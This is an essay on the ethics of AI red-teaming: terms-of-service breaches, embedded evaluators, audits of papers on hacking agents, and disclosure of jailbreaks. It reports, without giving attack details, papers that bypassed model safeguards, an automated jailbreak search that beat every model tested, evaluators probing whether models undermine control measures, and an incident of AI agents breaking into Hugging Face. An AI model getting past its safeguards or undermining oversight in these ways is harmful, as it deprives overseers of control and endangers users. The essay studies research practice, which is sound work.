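A well-written safe harbour can protect researchers without protecting a criminal who sells what he finds, because selling breaks its rules. But even if a company promises never to sue, an automatic system that monitors its logs may still close a researcher's account within days. The company could let researchers register in advance, but it would then be choosing its own critics unless someone independent handled the registrations.

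Whether it can be right to break a term of service depends on what the term is for. Suppose Priya wants to know whether a companion app encourages teenagers to stop eating. The company ignores her requests to test it, and its terms forbid false ages and automated messages. She opens three accounts as an invented 14-year-old and sends 500 messages. Leo has the same worry, but he joins the app's group chats and tests his prompts where real teenagers will read the answers.

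Both have broken the terms. The rule Leo broke protects children, and he should have obeyed it even if the company had never written it down. The rule Priya broke may also protect children when adults with bad intentions lie about their age, but enforcing it against her test mainly protects the company. The Menlo Report could allow what she did, provided she can defend it publicly and accepts the consequences, which might include losing her accounts or being sued.

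One objection is that Priya agreed to the terms, and that every researcher thinks their own test is harmless. That is a good reason to ask the company first and to have somebody outside the project check the plan. It doesn't seem a good reason to let a company prevent all testing of a product that could seriously hurt people. The excuse for breaking the terms is much weaker if the company has offered reasonable rules for testing. If Anthropic is right that Cathedral broke the rules of a programme it had chosen to use, Cathedral can't defend itself with the same argument as Priya.

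### Testing by agreement

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. Much of this work is reading and interviewing rather than attacking systems, but the arrangement also lets evaluators test systems they could not otherwise lawfully access.

Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be accountable to the public but can't publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or would help attackers. METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic can't veto a report, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

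OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. The terms also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation.

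Apollo Research has six people there for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them under control, and whether tests can provoke such attempts. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo treats its right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential to the agreement.

This kind of access lets evaluators find problems they would otherwise miss. Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors its models, which nobody can see by querying the finished product.

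The drawback of inside access is that evaluators may not be able to show the public what convinced them. METR's first report from inside Anthropic, in November, drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, and that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

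In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, METR had been able to say that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. The two reports were about different subjects, so this doesn't show that Anthropic became more secretive. More of what evaluators see may simply be commercially sensitive as they get closer to a company's research. METR was at least free to tell readers that most of the best evidence is missing.

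Some critics think the arrangements are too weak. Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee level" access to OpenAI, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise, but was glad that OpenAI was running it at all, voluntarily and with credible partners.

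Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concluded that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but banks can't remove those supervisors.

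Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority, but METR can leave and say why, or stay and publish how much the company removed. This works much like Schneier's threat of publication, and only on a company that has invited evaluators and cares about looking bad. Priya's companion app probably has no evaluators, and neither METR nor Apollo can do much for the customers of the 96 companies that had no way to receive a report.

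## Whether motives and ethics rules change what researchers do

Researchers who publish attacks on AI systems usually write that the work will make someone safer. Ethics boards and conferences can learn something from these statements if the researchers who make them also take more care. Otherwise, conferences could collect many such statements without protecting anyone.

### What 54 papers on hacking agents reported

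The closest evidence comes from *Recognition Without Mitigation*, in which Happe and Cito (2026) audited 54 papers whose main contribution was an AI agent that breaks into computers, either alone or with a person approving its commands. They found 35 of the papers by searching Scopus, a database of peer-reviewed work, and the other 19, all preprints, by following citations to two early papers. Happe scored each paper on eleven points, nearly all of which came from both the Menlo Report and the 2026 rules of security conferences. Two language models repeated the scoring, and Happe and Cito reviewed every disagreement.

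Of the 54 papers, 31 (57 percent) acknowledged that somebody could misuse the agent, but only eight (15 percent) reported a concrete measure against misuse. The measures were telling a company about a flaw, restricting access to the agent, and advising defenders on how to stop attackers who use language models. By contrast, 49 papers (91 percent) described how the researchers kept the agent under control during their experiment, for instance by running it in an isolated environment. Half the papers released the agent's code or prompts.

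Nine papers (17 percent) reported bypassing a language model's safeguards so that the model would help with the hacking, and none mentioned telling its developer. In three other papers, researchers contacted a developer, but about dangerous abilities they had noticed.

These agents use models to attack other systems, so most of the audit is only indirectly relevant to attacks on models. The nine bypasses are more relevant because each was a jailbreak, but the researchers needed them only as a step towards something else and may not have seen themselves as attacking the model. Nine papers are also too few to support much of a conclusion about jailbreak research in general.

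All 54 papers in the audit named somebody who would benefit, so that claim can't help anyone identify the careful researchers. Thirty-nine also mentioned the shortage of security testers or the value of making security testing available to more people.

Of the papers that recognised the danger, 52 percent offered defenders at least some general advice, compared with 9 percent of the others. The advice was usually short. Concrete measures appeared in 23 percent of the first group and 4 percent of the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

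The size of the gap also depends on what counts as a measure. Happe and Cito also tried a much more generous count, which included general advice and assumed that every paper that didn't mention releasing its code had withheld it for safety. By that count, 70 percent of the papers had taken some measure. The true figure is probably between the two counts, since some researchers withhold code for safety and others because they never tidied it up.

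### What published statements leave out

*Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) covers computer security as a whole. It reviews all 1,154 papers that the four leading security conferences published in 2024. The researchers recorded whether each paper discussed ethics, mentioned disclosure or reported a review by an ethics board, and looked for reasoning that matched the Menlo principles. Two people independently scored the first 460 papers. One person scored each of the rest, and the lead author rechecked a random tenth of all the papers.

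Of the papers reviewed, 839 (73 percent) did not discuss ethics. Most of these presented proofs, system designs or methods for finding flaws and did not study people or report a specific vulnerability, so the omission was often reasonable. Disclosure came up in 257 papers, and the balance of harms and benefits came up in 159. Only 36 mentioned the Menlo Report by name.

Even the papers that discussed ethics rarely showed how the researchers had reached a decision. They tended to report outcomes, such as a board's approval or a message to a vendor, and a few said only that the researchers had followed ethical guidelines, without naming them. The ethics statement in *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), a paper about a program that attacks language models, is more specific but still brief. It says the researchers reported every vulnerability to the model providers before publication, but doesn't give dates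 or say what the providers did.

Sri Ramulu and colleagues also interviewed 24 security researchers, and their answers suggest why papers contain so little ethical reasoning. Many rely on instinct or on what a supervisor taught them. Asked about fairness, one said, "It's not something I've ever studied." Researchers also tend to settle ethical questions in conversation with colleagues while planning a project, and nobody writes those conversations up.

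Several of the researchers interviewed had abandoned projects because they couldn't find an acceptable way to do them. One had wanted to replicate sophisticated cyberattacks but couldn't see how to do so ethically on a university network. An audit of published papers misses these abandoned projects, which are the cases where ethics changed researchers' conduct the most. However, everyone interviewed had agreed to talk about ethics, so they may have been more scrupulous than their colleagues.

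### What security conferences required in 2026

Conferences have some power over researchers who want to publish, because they can reject papers, but they were slow to use that power for ethics. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences. The first mention of research ethics was a single sentence from USENIX Security in 2013, and no call mentioned the Menlo Report until 2022, ten years after it appeared.

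A scandal seems to have hastened the adoption of ethics rules at security conferences. In 2021 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) accepted a paper whose authors had sent deliberately flawed code to Linux maintainers without their consent, and the authors later withdrew it. In 2022 IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up ethics committees, and in 2025 USENIX Security began to require an ethics section in every paper. Many authors were unprepared for the requirement, and the conference rejected over 20 percent of submissions in the first round, mainly because the section was missing.

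The 2026 rules from USENIX are the most demanding. Authors must consider everyone the research might affect, including companies and the research team, and explain how the experiments and the publication could each harm them. They must also say which harms they have reduced, which remain, and why they decided to do the research and to publish it. Anyone who prefers another method must justify it. A year earlier, USENIX offered its guidelines as one possible starting point and didn't require authors to follow them precisely.

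The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy requires an ethics section, but the section can consist of the word "None". ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* asks for one only if the work raises ethical concerns, and refers authors to the USENIX policy for details. According to Happe and Cito, the fourth conference, the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), expects authors to anticipate the harm their research and its publication could do. All four can reject a paper that deals with ethics inadequately.

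| | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | ACM CCS | NDSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics section | Always | Always, but may say "None" | If the work raises concerns | In some cases |
| Stakeholder analysis | Yes, or a justified alternative | No | In some cases, following USENIX | No |
| Account of mitigations | Yes, with the harms that remain | In some cases | In some cases | In some cases |
| Telling those who can fix a vulnerability | Before submission, unless there is a convincing reason to wait | By the deadline for replying to reviewers | In some cases, following USENIX | In some cases |

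The disclosure rules seem the most likely to change what researchers do, because they require an action by a certain date. Researchers can list stakeholders without changing the experiment, but if they have to tell a company about a flaw before submitting a paper, they must either do so or explain why they didn't. USENIX also asks whom they told and what happened as a result.

These rules apply less clearly to jailbreaks. USENIX lists jailbreaks among the attacks it wants papers on, but its disclosure rule covers "vulnerabilities". Experts disagree about whether a jailbreak is one, so an author could conclude in good faith that there was nothing to disclose.

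Other rules push authors to release their tools. USENIX and ACM CCS both expect authors to share the code and data that reviewers need to check the results. Authors may withhold something, for example because attackers could use it before a defence is in place, but they have to explain why. Some researchers who released hacking agents may have been trying to meet expectations like these.

### Have the rules changed anything?

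Happe and Cito's audit can't show whether the 2026 rules work, because most of the papers it covers came before the rules. They predict that the gap between recognising harm and preventing it may persist, because researchers can meet most of the requirements by describing stakeholders and possible harms.

Hantke and colleagues interviewed ten junior researchers and ten senior members of the field, most of whom had chaired a conference's programme or ethics committee. More than half of the 20 said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their work. One said they had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security in 2025 than for any other conference, and still used that analysis as a starting point. But two junior researchers described copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. A senior researcher compared this with strict password rules, which led people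 to reuse their passwords.

One programme chair thought the papers with the worst ethical problems came from authors who didn't realise that ethics applied to them. This is the best argument for requiring an ethics section in every paper, since authors who have to write one may notice that their work could hurt somebody, though perhaps only after the experiment is over. Researchers could once ask for advice about ethics before submitting a paper, but that service closed because few people used it.

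Machine learning conferences rely more on checklists. Several people whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed wanted security conferences to adopt a checklist like NeurIPS's, because it would give authors clearer guidance and reduce rejections over formalities. Language processing conferences use the Responsible NLP Checklist, which asks whether authors discussed limitations and risks, checked their data for personal information, and had an ethics board approve their data collection. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) answers the question about risks with "Yes. Section 9."

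That answer shows a reviewer where to look, but authors can complete this checklist without notifying the developer of a model they attacked. A team that has broken five companies' chatbots might have to contact all five companies before submitting to USENIX Security, but none before submitting to a language conference. If the team only posts a preprint, no conference's rules apply.

### Two reasons for not telling developers

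Owiredu-Ashley told none of the three developers about the successful attacks because the pretexts were already widely known. That is a good reason to publish without delay, but a weaker one for not contacting the companies. Owiredu-Ashley could have told them and published at once, as Carlini did in 2018.

The companies might also have learned that a familiar pretext still works on their newest models, which a developer may not know even if it knows that such pretexts sometimes work. Three of the four successes came on the first attempt, and all three language models that judged the answers gave them the highest possible score for compliance. Each model received each request in only one conversation, so any single result could have been a fluke, but the developer could easily have repeated the test.

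In Owiredu-Ashley's defence, few companies' policies accept jailbreak reports, and an independent researcher might reasonably expect no reply. But OpenAI, one of the three developers, does accept them.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, built a program that searches for jailbreaks and tested it on 36 models from 11 families. It eventually succeeded against every model, although they caution that the search stopped as soon as the program's own judge accepted an answer. They didn't notify the developers, because the test questions came from public collections, but they promised to do so in future work.

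The test questions are harmful requests that a model is supposed to refuse. The program's contribution is to find wordings that get them answered, and Alotaibi and Ahmed say that it can produce new attacks. A developer can't learn from a public list of harmful requests which wordings get past its safeguards. Notifying the developers of all 11 model families would probably have taken about a dozen messages. Alotaibi and Ahmed also promise to notify developers next time, so they seem to accept that notification is worthwhile, which makes it harder to see why they shouldn't have done it this time.

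A third paper shows that researchers can commit to disclosure even when their attack method is already known. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) used a published attack on five open-weight models, and its authors promise to notify the developers before releasing the attacks and the models' answers. This is also a promise about the future, but it commits them to acting before anyone else gets the data. They also tested only models they had permission to attack, even though this left fewer to study.

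### Why so few papers report protective measures

The least charitable explanation for the gap is that researchers are insincere, writing about safety because reviewers expect it and then doing nothing more. The copied ethics sections fit this explanation, as does a paper that claims to benefit defenders without telling them how to defend themselves. But people who cared only about appearances would probably claim more protective measures than these papers do, since a vague sentence about disclosure is easy to write. And the researchers who abandoned projects on ethical grounds gave up possible publications, if their accounts are accurate.

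*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) suggests that authors neglect ethics because they are unaware of what their work could lead to. This could explain the 23 papers on hacking agents that didn't mention misuse. It doesn't explain the 24 that recognised the danger but reported no concrete measure, unless their authors thought mentioning it was enough.

Many AI companies lack reporting channels, which could explain some of the silence about jailbreaks. But researchers can restrict access to a tool or advise defenders without a company's cooperation, and few papers reported doing either. Researchers on three papers did contact developers about dangerous abilities, so at least some developers could be reached.

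Page limits are another possible explanation. The 19 preprints in the hacking audit, which had no page limit, discussed ethics roughly one and a half times as often as the other 35 papers. Every paper that reported disclosing a vulnerability, consulting an ethics process or restricting access was a preprint. The numbers are small, and Happe and Cito found no statistically significant difference between the groups. Preprints reported getting round safeguards about as often as the other papers, and none of them mentioned telling the developer, which would have taken one sentence. USENIX Security, IEEE S&P and ACM CCS now give ethics sections their own space, so if page limits were a major cause, later papers should report more protective measures.

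Researchers may also have taken precautions without writing them down, so Happe and Cito describe a missing measure as a gap in reporting rather than an accusation. Underreporting could account for much of the difference between 15 and 70 percent, because 23 papers didn't say whether the code was available. It is a less convincing explanation for the nine jailbreaks, since security researchers often mention disclosure when they have done it, as 257 papers did in 2024. If researchers had reported all nine to the developers, at least one paper would probably have mentioned it.

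Precautions that researchers took but didn't write up therefore probably explain a good part of the low figure for protective measures. Researchers most likely didn't report the jailbreaks because they saw them as a routine step in building an agent. Happe and Cito also suggest this, noting that the habit goes back to the field's two earliest papers.

### How to find out

Researchers could test these explanations by comparing what papers say with what developers received. They could collect every paper from one year that reports a jailbreak of a commercial model, ask the authors in confidence what they did, and ask the developers which authors had contacted them and when. If developers had heard from most of the authors whose papers didn't mention disclosure, the gap would mainly reflect disclosures that the papers left out. If they had heard from hardly any, the comparison wouldn't explain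 why.

A conference could run an experiment to test what makes researchers more likely to report attacks to developers. It would ask every team that registers an attack paper for an ordinary ethics section and randomly assign the teams to four groups. The first group would get nothing extra, the second an additional page, and the third a short form that forwards a report to the right developers. The fourth would have to say whom they had told and on what date. The developers' records would then show which groups had sent more reports.

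If the form led to many more reports to developers, a lack of channels had been holding researchers back. If the question about dates worked as well without the form, most researchers could have found a channel but needed a reminder or a reason to use it. The extra page should change what authors write but not how many reports developers receive. Authors who said they cared about the public but ignored a five-minute form would look less sincere. Some might have believed that the developer already knew, so the organisers should ask them.

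Testing whether motives matter would take longer. A research team could ask several hundred people starting attack projects why they chose them, before anyone knew the results. It could then check how each person handled any flaws they found. The team would need to compare people who found similar flaws, because a website bug is much easier to report than a jailbreak. If people who did the work for fun warned developers as often and as promptly as people who wanted to protect the public, that would support Carlini's view better than his own career does. People may behave better when they know they are being watched, so the team should rely on records that developers already keep and ask about motives as one question among many.
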